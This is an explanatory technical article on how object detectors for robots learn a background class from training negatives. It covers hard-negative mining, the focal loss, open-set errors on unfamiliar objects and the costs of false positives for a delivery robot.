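# Background classes in robot object detection: do the training negatives match what the robot meets?

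## What a background class is and what it assumes

Object detection is the task of finding every instance of certain kinds of object in an image and drawing a box around each one. Robots use it to find pedestrians, traffic lights, parked cars or weeds. The program that does this, called a detector, must learn from labelled photographs what the objects of interest look like and what everything else looks like. Everything else goes into a single category, the background class, and each training example of that class is called a negative.

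Developers cannot photograph everything that isn't the target object. They collect negatives from some streets in some weather, and the robot then drives down other streets. In *Knowing When We Don't Know* (2013), Grimmett, Paul and colleagues at Oxford pointed out that detectors depend on the assumption that the negatives represent what the robot will meet. This assumption often fails in practice, and they doubted that larger training sets would make it hold for robots that work for long periods.

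### From an image to a list of detections

Picture a knee-high robot that carries groceries along city pavements. It has one camera and a detector for one kind of object, pedestrians.

The detector cuts each camera image into candidate regions, which overlap and come in many sizes. Early detectors slid a window across the image. Later ones use a separate network to propose promising regions, or start from a fixed set of boxes. In 2020, Dhamija, Günther and colleagues observed in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* that whatever the regions are called (windows, crops, region proposals, anchor boxes), the core idea is to estimate how probable it is that each known class is present in a region. That estimate is the confidence, a score between 0 and 1. The detector reports only the regions that score above a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, a region that scores 0.7 becomes a detection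 and one that scores 0.3 is discarded.

A detector should assign nearly all the regions it examines to the background class. Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues write in *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*, the 2016 journal version of the Oxford work, that scanning a whole urban scene for pedestrians is likely to yield many thousands more negatives than positives.

One pedestrian usually produces a cluster of high-scoring regions, so most detectors remove the duplicates. The standard procedure, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the best remaining box. *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) gives 30% as a typical limit. Some newer detectors skip this step. *YOLO26* (2026) analyses one that outputs unique boxes directly. Such a detector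 still has to give low scores to regions without a pedestrian, so it needs negatives as much as older detectors do.

### Counting right and wrong detections

To score a detector, people draw boxes by hand around the pedestrians in a set of test images. A detection matches a hand-drawn box if the two overlap enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Dollár, Wojek and colleagues compared sixteen pedestrian detectors in *Pedestrian Detection* (2012). They required a value above 0.5 and found that the exact limit hardly matters below about 0.6.

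A detection that matches a pedestrian is a true positive (TP), a detection that matches no pedestrian is a false positive (FP), and a pedestrian with no matching detection is a false negative (FN). Dollár's group let each hand-drawn box match only one detection, so a second detection of the same person also counts as a false positive. The background class concerns only the false positives where no pedestrian was present.

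The common measures are ratios of these counts:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of detections that are right.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of pedestrians that the detector finds. The miss rate is 1 minus recall.
- False positives per image = FP / number of images.

Suppose the delivery robot's developers test their detector on 100 images that contain 50 pedestrians, and try three thresholds.

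| Threshold | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | False positives per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 2 | 20 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 45 | 45 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

With a lower threshold, a detector finds more pedestrians but also reports more lamp posts as pedestrians. Average precision summarizes this trade-off in one number. To compute it, an evaluator varies the threshold, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018, *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*). For a detector with several classes, mean average precision is the mean of this number over the classes. *Towards Large-Scale Small Object Detection* (2022) describes a later refinement in which the COCO benchmark, a large collection of everyday photographs, also averages over ten overlap limits from 0.5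 to 0.95, so tighter boxes score higher.

Precision depends on how many pedestrians the robot meets, as well as on the detector. Suppose the delivery robot moves to a quiet suburb, where 100 images contain only 5 pedestrians, and the threshold stays at 0.5. If the detector's error rates on people and background stay the same, it finds 4 pedestrians and reports 10 false positives. Precision falls from 0.80 to 0.29, while false positives per image stay at 0.10. Dollár's group preferred false positives per image for vehicles because there is typically an upper limit on how many a vehicle can tolerate, regardless of the number of pedestrians.

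These numbers hold only for the background in the test images. The threshold has the same limitation, because developers usually choose the value that gives the best mean average precision on a test set of the known classes (*FindMeIfYouCan*, 2025). Dhamija and colleagues also complained that the standard benchmarks lump together false positives on unfamiliar objects and false positives on random patches of texture, although a developer would want to know which had occurred. Tests on pre-cut patches can mislead further. Dollár and colleagues found that scores on cropped windows correlate only weakly with scores on full images, partly because the test windows are typically not the ones a detector scans when it searches a whole image.

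### Two defined classes, or one class and everything else

Grimmett and colleagues contrasted detection with a simpler task, where a classifier chooses between two well-defined classes. Their example was two German road signs, "stop" and "lorries prohibited". Each class has a definite look, and a few hundred pictures cover most of the ways it can appear.

The pedestrian detector has one class like that. Its other class, background, is defined only by exclusion. Hedges, wheelie bins, shadows, reflections in shop windows and half a parked van have in common only that they are not pedestrians.

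With a background class, a detector in principle never meets an unseen class, because anything that isn't a target counts as background. Both of the sign classifier's possible answers are wrong for a roadworks sign, which belongs to a third class absent from training, whereas the pedestrian detector can correctly label a snowman as background even if its training images contained no snow. The Oxford group recognised that the detector relies instead on an assumption that the negatives are "sufficiently representative to capture any non-class object likely to be encountered". They added that this often does not hold, which leads to a significant number of misclassifications.

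Their wording is mainly about coverage, meaning that the negatives should include something like whatever the robot is likely to meet. Frequency also matters, because most training methods lower the average error over the training examples. A kind of object that supplies one negative in ten thousand therefore has almost no effect on the result, even if the robot passes one every morning. Both requirements rest on the statistical assumption that training data and working data are independent draws from the same distribution. Grimmett and colleagues wrote that reality routinely violates this assumption in robotics.

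Detectors differ in where they put the background. Dhamija and colleagues sorted them by design:

- Some early neural detectors, such as OverFeat, had no background class. The probabilities of the known classes had to add up to 1, so every region received some known label. For the delivery robot, with its single class, this would mean a pedestrian in every region. Developers have abandoned the approach.
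- Faster R-CNN and SSD, two widely used designs, add one class to the list. The probability of background and the probabilities of all known classes together add up to 1.
- RetinaNet asks a separate yes-or-no question for each known class. It has no explicit background output, but the negatives still teach it when to answer no.
- The early YOLO detectors first compute an "objectness" score, meant as the probability that a region holds any known object. Dhamija's group found that the score is also high for many objects that the detector does not know.

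All three designs in use learn from examples which regions to reject, whether or not they have an output called "background", so the 2013 assumption applies to each of them.

### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

Robotics researchers have terms for the ways the assumption can fail. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (Miller, Nicholson and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes known classes, which have labelled positive examples, from two kinds of non-object. Known unknowns are present among the training negatives, while unknown unknowns are absent from training and first appear when the robot is at work. A robot that can meet unknown unknowns operates in open-set conditions, which Miller's group considered normal for mobile robots.

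Suppose that the developers of the delivery robot collected their negatives over one summer in one city. Lamp posts, hedges, wheelie bins and parked bicycles are then known unknowns. In December the robot meets a snowman, and a mannequin outside a clothes shop. Both are unknown unknowns, and both are worryingly close in shape to a person. If the developers photograph some snowmen and retrain the detector, snowmen become known unknowns, because the term describes an object's relation to a particular training set, not how strange the object is. The border is also blurred. Miller's group noted that known unknowns need not fall into meaningful categories, so there is no right answer to whether a red bin is a new kind of thing to a detector that has seen only green ones.

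Dhamija and colleagues added the term "unknown known" for an object of a known class that looks unfamiliar, such as a pedestrian bent under an umbrella in heavy rain. The detector may miss such an object, and better training negatives will not prevent this false negative.

Both groups gave real examples of unknown unknowns. On images from a robot on a university campus, the standard detector in Miller's comparison labelled a drinks shelf as a refrigerator four times. Dhamija's group ran detectors trained to detect twenty classes, including cows and horses but not elephants. These labelled elephants as cows or horses with confidences of up to 0.96, which is too high for any sensible threshold to filter out.

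Dhamija's group went too far in concluding that it is unrealistic to expect a detector to reject object classes it never saw. It is fair to say that the world has infinitely many object classes and that no dataset can sample them all, but the Oxford assumption concerns only the objects a robot is likely to meet, which for a grocery robot is a much shorter list. A detector also need not have seen an object to reject it. A new model of bin may get a low score because it looks enough like the old bins, or little enough like a person.

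Measurements support this more moderate view. *FindMeIfYouCan* explains that a detector can either report an unknown object as a known class or ignore it. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) compared the confidence that one current detector assigned to known objects, unknown objects and plain background. On average, known objects scored 0.530 above background and unknown objects only 0.126 above it, with substantial overlap between the two. The typical unknown object therefore scores much like background, and ignoring it can be correct, as when a pedestrian detector ignores a snowman. The problem is the minority of unknown objects that score like the elephants. The averages give little indication of how large that minority will be on a given street.

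### What the errors cost a robot that acts

A false positive in a photo album is a nuisance. A robot acts on its detections, and Grimmett and colleagues worked through the consequences in 2016 with a robot that can either stop or go. Let *p* be the probability that something is in the way, let *M* be the cost of driving on when it is, and let *S* be the cost of stopping for nothing. Going has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *S*. The robot should go only if

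*p* < *S* / (*S* + *M*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the dividing line is at 0.5. If a collision is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the line drops to 0.01, and the robot stops for anything with more than a one per cent chance of being a pedestrian. It then fails to stop for real pedestrians who score below 0.01 and stops needlessly for bins and hedges that score above it. For automatic emergency braking, according to the same paper, a needless stop is the worse error, because a missed chance to brake leaves the driver no worse off than without the system. If a needless stop is nine times as bad as a miss, the line moves up to 0.9. A snowman that scores 0.96 triggers the brakes at all three settings.

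The calculation assumes that the detector's confidence is accurate, so the Oxford group went on to test which classifiers are uncertain when they are wrong. In other applications, a false positive does damage directly. A weed-spraying robot kills a crop plant that it mistakes for a weed, and a robot that injects pests with poison cannot undo an injection.

On 26 October 2026, a delivery robot operated by Starship Technologies entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, and up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). Starship attributed the misread signal to night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*.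 In that explanation, Starship did not say that a detector mistook the advertisement for a green light. Still, a signal detector's negatives should include bright shapes near crossings that are not traffic signals. The injured were standing passengers on the bus, and a calculation that weighs only a collision against a delay would omit such injuries.

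## Where the negatives come from and how they are used in training

A detector's negatives usually come from the same photographs as its positives. A street scene with two labelled pedestrians also contains hedges, kerbs and parked vans. The delivery robot's developers can cut patches at random from the parts where nobody drew a box and use each patch as a "background" example. This takes no extra photography or labelling, but the negatives can include only what was on those streets on those days.

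Modern detectors no longer need the patches as separate files. During training, the detector produces candidate regions for each image, and the training program labels each one by comparing it with the hand-drawn boxes.

### How overlap turns a region into a negative

A region drawn tightly around a pedestrian is a positive and a patch of sky is a negative, but a region that holds half a pedestrian could be labelled as either. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, settled this by experiment for R-CNN, an early deep-network detector. They tried several limits on intersection over union, counting every region below the limit as background, and chose 0.3. Compared with that setting, a limit of 0.5 lowered mean average precision by 5 points, and a limit of 0 lowered it by 4.

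Later detectors set their own overlap limits for negatives. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) uses anchors, which are boxes of preset sizes and shapes at every position in the image. An anchor is positive if it overlaps a labelled object by more than 0.7 and negative if it overlaps every labelled object by less than 0.3. Anchors in between have no effect on training. RetinaNet, from *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017), has a narrower gap between the two thresholds, and a pedestrian-only detector in *Is Faster R-CNN Doing Well for Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) has no gap. Fast R-CNN, the predecessor of Faster R-CNN, takes its negatives only from regions that partly overlap a labelled object, because these are more likely to be hard negatives, according to *Bootstrapping Face Detection with Hard Negative Examples* (2016).

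| Detector and stage | Overlap for an object | Overlap for background | Left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-CNN, network | 0.5 or more | below 0.5 | nothing |
| R-CNN, final classifier | the labelled box itself | below 0.3 | the rest |
| Fast R-CNN | above 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 | below 0.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, proposals | above 0.7, or the best match | below 0.3 | the rest |
| RetinaNet | 0.5 or more | below 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
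| Pedestrian-only proposals | above 0.5 | the rest | nothing |

If a labelled pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and a candidate region of the same size is shifted 20 pixels to the right, the two share 2,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so their overlap is 0.33. Four of the six rules in the table label this region as background, even though it contains half the pedestrian, and the other two leave it out.

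Fast R-CNN's rule excludes negatives that overlap no labelled object. If the labelled objects are pedestrians, the classifier never trains on a lamp post at the far end of the street, because it overlaps none of them, and a photograph of an empty street supplies no negatives.

Some newer detectors have dropped fixed overlap limits. The detector in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) instead picks the best few grid locations for each labelled object. During training it has two sets of outputs. The first matches each object to up to ten locations, and the second, which makes the detections by default, matches it to exactly one. In the second set, training therefore pushes a neighbouring location on the same pedestrian towards a low score, even though a person is there, so that the detector doesn't report anyone twice.

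The same group found that earlier versions could leave the smallest objects with no positive location, because no grid point fell inside the box. To address this, they enlarge very small boxes when picking locations, then train on the true box. For a robot, the smallest boxes often belong to the most distant pedestrians.

### Too many easy negatives

A detector that tests every position examines about 100,000 candidates per image, and Lin and colleagues gave 1,000 background regions per object region as an example of the imbalance. Most of these negatives are easy to reject, such as a patch of road that looks nothing like a person. Each one still adds a tiny error to the total that training reduces, and together these errors can outweigh the few large ones on people and person-shaped bins. When they do, training mostly makes the detector more confident that road is background.

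The simplest remedy is to train on only some of the negatives. For each training step, Girshick and colleagues drew 32 object regions and 96 background regions. Ren and colleagues drew 256 anchors at random from one image, with up to half of them positive, and filled any shortfall in positives with negatives.

A typical image in their system has about 21,600 anchors. If two pedestrians account for ten positive anchors, 246 of the 256 sampled anchors are negatives, little more than 1% of the negatives available. A wheelie bin that occupies 20 anchors has roughly a one in five chance of appearing in a given draw. *Bootstrapping Face Detection with Hard Negative Examples* warns that detectors trained on such random draws tend to produce more false alarms.

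Drawing a fixed share of positives also changes what the detector's confidence means. Suppose that one region in four holds a pedestrian in the training draws but only one in 1,000 does on the street, and that the detector's scores are accurate for the training mixture. A region that scores 0.5 then has even odds of holding a pedestrian in training. On the street the odds are about 333 times lower, so only about 0.3% of such regions hold a pedestrian, and this is the figure the robot should use to decide whether to stop.

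The first stage of a two-stage detector also removes most of the road and sky before the second stage trains, by cutting the candidates to one or two thousand regions that probably contain an object.

### Hard-negative mining

Researchers had met the problem long before deep networks. Sung and Poggio (1994), in *Example Based Learning for View-Based Human Face Detection*, trained a face detector on windows of 19 by 19 pixels. Every window that is not a face is a valid negative, so even a few photographs yield far too many to store. They proposed a "boot-strap" strategy that keeps only the informative ones:

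1. Start with a small and possibly incomplete set of negatives.
2. Train the detector on the positives and the current negatives.
3. Run the detector on new images, collect the windows that it wrongly detects as faces, and add them to the negatives.
4. Return to step 2.

This is now called hard-negative mining. Sung and Poggio's training set held 47,316 windows, of which 4,150 were faces.

Rowley, Baluja and Kanade (1998) adapted the method in *Neural Network-Based Face Detection*. They remarked that a representative sample of images with faces is easy to get, but one of images without faces is much harder to get. The Oxford group made a similar complaint in 2013. Rowley and his colleagues started with 1,000 randomly generated images as negatives. They then ran the partly trained detector on scenery photographs without faces, added as many as 250 of its false detections to the negatives at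 a time, and continued training from where it had stopped.

Images without the target object suit this procedure because any detection in them must be an error, so nobody has to check it. Rowley's group used 120 such photographs, which contained 146 million windows in total. A typical run kept about 8,000 of these windows as negatives, or one in 18,000.

Later work reduced the computation mining needs. Girshick and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving after one pass over the images. Online hard example mining does the search within each training step. The program computes the error on every candidate, removes near-duplicates, and trains on the candidates with the largest errors.

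Sung and Poggio believed that more training examples, and more varied ones, could make their system "arbitrarily robust". A larger training set alone would not achieve this, because mining finds the detector's errors only in the images it is given. Repeated mining of summer photographs, for example, will not find the errors that snowmen would cause. A robot can also mine its errors while operating, but it needs a way to identify which detections were wrong.

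### The focal loss

Lin and colleagues kept all the negatives and changed how much each one counts. Let *q* be the probability that the detector gives to the correct answer. For a negative, *q* is 1 minus the confidence. The ordinary training error, called cross-entropy, is −ln(*q*). The focal loss multiplies it by a factor that shrinks as the detector becomes surer of the right answer:

focal loss = −(1 − *q*)^γ × ln(*q*)

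The setting γ controls how strongly easy examples lose weight. With γ = 0 the formula reduces to cross-entropy, and γ = 2 worked best in their tests. Here are two negatives for the delivery robot, with γ = 2:

| Negative | Confidence that it is a pedestrian | *q* | Cross-entropy | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge (easy) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.00105 |
| Wheelie bin (hard) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.87 |

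The bin counts 22 times as much as the hedge under cross-entropy and about 1,770 times as much under the focal loss. If an image contains 10,000 regions like the hedge and 10 like the bin, the hedges make up 98% of the total error under cross-entropy but only 36% under the focal loss, so training concentrates on the bins.

Lin's group first tried training with plain cross-entropy, which failed. Training became stable once they set the network to start with a confidence of about 0.01 everywhere, and average precision on COCO then reached 30.2. Giving positives extra weight raised this to 31.1, and the focal loss raised it to 34.0. With a larger network, the focal loss reached 36.0, compared with 32.8 for the best version of online hard example mining. These comparisons used detectors that test every position, where the imbalance is worst. The group also reported that the exact formula matters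 little as long as it gives easy examples less weight.

The focal loss makes labelling errors more harmful. As the same paper remarks, it does the opposite of robust losses, which give less weight to examples with very large errors. If an annotator overlooks a pedestrian, the region goes into training as background. When the detector correctly scores it 0.9, the focal loss gives this mistaken negative as much weight as the bin. Hard-negative mining also makes such errors more harmful, because it would select the region for its high score.

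### What a negative changes in each design

The effect of a negative also depends on which scores the detector produces, so it differs among the four designs that Dhamija and colleagues distinguished:

| Design | Effect of a negative in training |
|---|---|
| No background class (OverFeat) | None, because there is no correct answer to train towards |
| Explicit background class (Faster R-CNN, SSD) | Raises the background score, which lowers the others |
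| One-versus-rest, with separate class scores (RetinaNet) | Lowers every class score |
| Objectness (early YOLO) | Lowers the objectness score |

Scoring each class separately helps when objects overlap. In an example from Dhamija's group, a person sits on a chair with a cat on their lap, so one region holds three known objects and all three scores should be high. With an explicit background class, the three scores could add up to at most 1.

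For a detector with a single class, the second and third designs are mathematically the same. If the network computes a raw score *a* for pedestrian and *b* for background, the usual conversion to probabilities gives the pedestrian e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*). This equals 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)), which is the formula for a single yes-or-no score based on *a* − *b*. Ren and colleagues mention in a footnote that either form would work for their proposal stage, which also makes only one yes-or-no decision. The delivery robot's developers can therefore worry less about the choice of design than about the negatives.

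An explicit background class matters mainly in training, where it pushes the other class scores down. Dhamija and colleagues reported that the background score is higher than the correct class's score even for known objects, so evaluators compare each class score with the threshold separately instead of picking the highest output.

Transformer detectors introduced a new form of negative, which belongs to a "query" instead of a fixed region. DETR, the first of these detectors, has a fixed number of queries, each of which can report one object. In training, a matching procedure pairs every labelled object with exactly one query, and the unpaired queries are trained to output "no object", an explicit background class. With 100 queries and two labelled pedestrians, 98 queries are negatives. Many later transformer detectors, beginning with Deformable DETR, replaced this class with separate scores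 for each object class.

Current YOLO detectors have also moved to a separate score for each class. According to Jocher and colleagues, YOLO26's denser set of outputs has four numbers for the box and one for each class at each of 8,400 locations. A pedestrian-only detector of this kind produces five numbers per location, none of which represents background or objectness. One-versus-rest is thus the common design in 2025 and 2026, and the background is only the set of locations where training pushed the scores down.

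### Objects that nobody labelled

Annotators draw boxes only around the classes on their list. The training program treats everything else as background, including unlisted objects such as dogs, prams and road signs. In *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* (2022), Saito, Hu and colleagues found that when annotators label 20 of the 80 classes in COCO, an unlabelled object has a 17.4% chance of serving as a negative in each training pass.

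Whether unlabelled objects should count as negatives depends on the detector's job. A pedestrian detector should reject dogs and road signs, so for the delivery robot most unlabelled objects are correct and useful negatives. The exceptions are pedestrians the annotators overlooked. The practice does harm when a robot must notice every object in its way, including kinds nobody listed, because training teaches the detector to ignore unlabelled objects.

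Saito's group wanted the second kind of detector, and removed the unlabelled objects by "background erasing". Their program cuts out a random patch one eighth of the image's width and height and enlarges it to the size of the full image. The enlarged patch is a blurred background of asphalt or grass that is unlikely to contain a recognisable object. The program then cuts out the labelled objects along their outlines and pastes them onto this background.

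A detector trained only on these artificial pictures does poorly on real ones. The group therefore trained its detector to find objects in the artificial pictures and to outline labelled objects in the real ones. The outlining is trained only inside labelled boxes, so it never teaches the network to suppress detections of unlabelled objects.

The detector trained on 20 classes and was then tested on the other 60. Its average recall, over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 and with up to 100 detections per image, rose from 10.9% to 30.8%. The best alternative tested, which took negatives mostly from inside labelled boxes, reached 18.0%. Recall on elephants rose from 28.6% to 67.2%, but recall on broccoli, which resembles none of the 20 training classes, reached only 8.3%. The gain was also small on street scenes, from 11.1% to 14.0%, when the detector had trained on eight classes of road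 user. The gain for a sidewalk robot should be closer to the one on street scenes.

Singh, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Open-World Object Localization by Discovering Background*, kept the real images and looked for reliable negatives. Their method, BOWL, relies on the observation that small patches which recur across many photographs, such as sky, grass, brick and white wall, are almost never objects. BOWL cuts unlabelled photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, uses an existing vision network to find patches that look alike, and keeps examples of the 1,000 most common kinds. During training, a region that resembles one of these examples becomes a negative. Regions that match neither an example nor a labelled object do not affect training.

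On the same split of 20 and 60 classes, BOWL found 37.5% of the new objects. OLN, an earlier method that uses no background regions, found 33.2%, and a standard Faster R-CNN found 27.3%. The two groups' ordinary detectors found very different shares of the new objects, 10.9% and 27.3%, so these results don't show which group's method is better. When "person" was the only labelled class, BOWL and OLN did about equally well, so the delivery robot's developers would gain little from BOWL unless they labelled more classes.

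Both papers measure how many new objects a detector finds, but not how often it mistakes a bin for a person. The methods might even make that mistake more common. Background erasing removes bins and lamp posts from the negatives, and BOWL keeps mostly plain surfaces. The remaining negatives are unlikely to contain unlabelled objects, but a pedestrian detector learns most from negatives that look like people. A robot that needs to find new objects and also tell people from bins may be better off with two detectors, or at least two sets of outputs.

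### Millions of negatives from a few streets

A large number of negatives can cover less variety than the count suggests. The 146 million windows in Rowley's experiment came from only 120 photographs. If the delivery robot's developers train a YOLO26-style detector on 5,000 photographs, they have about 42 million locations, nearly all negative. But neighbouring locations show almost the same pixels, and the photographs may come from a few dozen streets in one summer. Sampling, mining and the focal loss change how much each of these negatives counts in training, but they don't add negatives from other streets or seasons.

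The choice of photographs narrows the coverage further. To collect images of pedestrians, developers photograph busy pavements in daylight, so the negatives are the things near people at those times. The robot will also cross loading bays and empty car parks at six in the morning. If the photographs came from a car or a hand-held camera, they show benches and prams from above, but the knee-high robot's camera views them from below. Photographs without pedestrians could fill some of these gaps, but only if developers take them along the robot's route, at its height and in the months when it will work.

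## Why unfamiliar inputs are detected as objects

If the delivery robot passes a closed parasol outside a café and its training photographs contained no parasols, the detector must still output a confidence for that region. This confidence depends on how the parasol compares with the pedestrians and negatives in the training set.

### What the confidence compares

Take all the training regions that share one appearance, *x*, and let *s* be the share of them that are pedestrians. If the detector gives them all the confidence *p*, their average cross-entropy is

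−*s* × ln(*p*) − (1 − *s*) × ln(1 − *p*).

This error is smallest when *p* = *s*. A detector that trains well with cross-entropy therefore outputs the share of pedestrians among the training examples with a given appearance.

Three quantities determine this share. Let π be the fraction of all training examples that are pedestrians. Let *f*(*x*) be the density of pedestrians at *x*, meaning how common that appearance is among pedestrians, and let *b*(*x*) be the density of the training negatives there. Bayes' rule then gives

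P(pedestrian | *x*) = π*f*(*x*) / (π*f*(*x*) + (1 − π)*b*(*x*)).

For a given π, the score depends only on the ratio of *f* to *b*. If half the training examples are pedestrians, a region with *f* = 0.001 and *b* = 0.00001 scores 0.99, because it resembles the negatives even less than it resembles a pedestrian. If *b* were 0.001, the region would score 0.5, although it would resemble a pedestrian just as much.

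The formula has no term for how common *x* is on the street where the robot works. If *b*(*x*) is close to zero because the developers never photographed anything like *x*, even a poor match to a pedestrian scores near 1.

### A detector with a single measurement

Imagine a simplified detector that measures only how tall and narrow a shape is. On its scale, pedestrians follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The training negatives are all hedges, bins and parked cars, and follow a normal distribution with mean −2 and the same standard deviation. Half the training examples are pedestrians. The logarithm of the odds that a shape is a pedestrian is then

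ln(*f*(*x*) / *b*(*x*)) = ((*x* + 2)² − (*x* − 2)²) / 2 = 4*x*,

and the confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−4*x*)).

| Shape | *x* | Standard deviations from the average pedestrian | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average negative | −2 | 4 | 0.0003 |
| Halfway between the two averages | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Average pedestrian | 2 | 0 | 0.9997 |
| Closed parasol | 5 | 3 | 0.999999998 |

The parasol is a poor match for a pedestrian, since only about one pedestrian in 740 is that tall and narrow. But it lies seven standard deviations from the average negative, so its appearance is about 485 million times as common among pedestrians as among the negatives. The detector's confidence that the parasol is a pedestrian is about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹, higher than its confidence for an average pedestrian, so any threshold that rejects the parasol also rejects the average pedestrian.

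If pedestrians make up a more realistic one in 1,000 training examples, the log-odds fall by 6.9 for every input, but the parasol still scores 0.999998.

This detector is also the best possible one for its training data, so a larger network or another million hedges and bins from the same distribution could not improve it. The right kind of negatives would help. If parasols made up a tenth of the negatives, with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, a parasol at 5 would score 0.10 and the average pedestrian would still score 0.999.

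### Open space risk

The simplified detector reports a pedestrian for every value of *x* above 0, however large. Walter Scheirer and colleagues gave this weakness a name in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). They called the part of the input space far from any known example "open space". Open space risk is the share of everything the classifier accepts as an object that lies in open space. If *h*(*x*) is 1 where the classifier reports an object and 0 elsewhere, then

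open space risk = (integral of *h* over open space) / (integral of *h* over the whole space considered).

For the simplified detector, everything more than three standard deviations from the average pedestrian counts as open space. If the scale ends at 12, the detector accepts all values from 0 to 12, and values from 5 to 12 are open space, so the open space risk is 58%. If the scale ends at 102, the risk is 95%, and it approaches 100% as the scale grows. A detector that accepted only values between 0 and 5 would have no open space risk.

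Bendale and Boult, who proposed a network layer for rejecting unknown classes, attributed confident labels on meaningless images to the network having to choose one of the known classes. A background class gives the network another answer. Dhamija and colleagues wrote that this helps it reject some unknown objects, but that neither a background class nor a separate yes-or-no score for each class bounds the open space risk, which is the risk of assigning a known class to inputs far from the training data.

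A background class does not bound the risk because it changes the detector's output only where its negatives have some influence. In the simplified detector, the parasols in the negatives would limit the accepted range to values between about 0 and 4.3, so it would be bounded on both sides. But inputs to that detector lie on a line, which has only two directions. An image region contains thousands of pixel values, and negatives that bound the accepted range in one direction may leave it unbounded in most others. *LORD* (2023) also notes a practical limit, which is that a network that models all non-objects as a single class has to represent the complexity of that class. For a robot, the class includes sky, hedges and mannequins.

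Open space risk is a poor guide to how often a robot will make mistakes, because the integral weights every possible input equally and nearly all possible images are random noise that no camera will ever record. A robot could have a high open space risk and few false positives if the things on its route happened to resemble its training negatives. The lack of a bound means only that the training method does not guarantee few false positives.

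### Confidence far from the training data

The density formula describes an ideal classifier. Where there are hardly any training examples of either kind, a real network has to extrapolate. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU networks, a common type, extrapolate badly. A ReLU network computes weighted sums and replaces negative results with zero. It therefore divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

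Their proof has four steps:

1. Take almost any input *x* and multiply it by a growing number α. The regions are convex, so the path cannot return to a region it has left. There are finitely many of them, so the path eventually stays in one region for good.
2. In that last region, the raw score of class *k* is α × (*v*ₖ · *x*) + *a*ₖ, where *v*ₖ and *a*ₖ are fixed.
3. The class with the largest *v*ₖ · *x* pulls ahead of all the others, and its lead grows in proportion to α.
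4. The conversion from raw scores to probabilities depends on these leads, so the confidence in that class approaches 1.

The proof needs one mild condition, that no two classes have the same *v*ₖ in a region. Dividing all the raw scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, does not prevent the result, because the leads still grow without limit. Hein's group also proved that radial basis function networks, which are based on distance to the training examples, give every class nearly the same probability far from the data.

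The theorem guarantees high confidence in some class, but in a detector with a background class, that class could be background. In the simplified detector, confidence in "pedestrian" approaches 1 to the right and 0 to the left. Inputs far from the training data therefore don't always cause false positives, but ordinary training does nothing to ensure that background gets the high confidence in every direction. The proof also doesn't cover the smooth activation functions common in recent detectors.

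Pixel values are bounded, so α cannot grow forever, and Hein's group noted that the theorem does not directly apply to images. They therefore tested the effect by multiplying the pixel values of random noise images until a classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor ranged from 1.5 to 28.1 across their four ordinary classifiers. When they forced the pixel values back into the valid range, confidence stayed above 95% for at least 98.7% of the images.

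Ordinary photographs caused errors too. A classifier for ten kinds of animals and vehicles had an average confidence of 0.949 on its own test images and 0.800 on photographs of house numbers. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the test images also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

These classifiers had no background class, but one of the group's remedies was similar: they added noise images to the training set and trained the classifier to give all ten classes equal confidence on them. Average confidence on noise fell from 0.825 to 0.100, the lowest possible value with ten classes, and on house numbers it fell to 0.327. It barely changed on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of other everyday things, going from 0.764 to 0.761, so noise is a poor substitute for negatives that resemble what a robot will meet.

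*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) describes an extra class whose score is constructed so that it provably comes to dominate the original classes as an input moves away from the training data. An ordinary background class learns its score from negatives and has no such guarantee. Even the constructed class would not necessarily reject the parasol, which is only three standard deviations from the average pedestrian. Unfamiliar objects on a pavement are usually about this close to a known class, and the theorems concern inputs much further away.

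### Tests with unknown objects

To measure the effect in real detectors, researchers need test images whose objects are known to be absent from the labelled classes. Dhamija's group devised the first such test. They trained detectors on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, an older collection of labelled photographs, and tested them on VOC images mixed with a growing number of COCO images that showed other objects. They summarized the damage as "wilderness impact", which compares precision with and without the unknown objects:

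wilderness impact = (precision on known classes alone / precision with unknown objects added) − 1.

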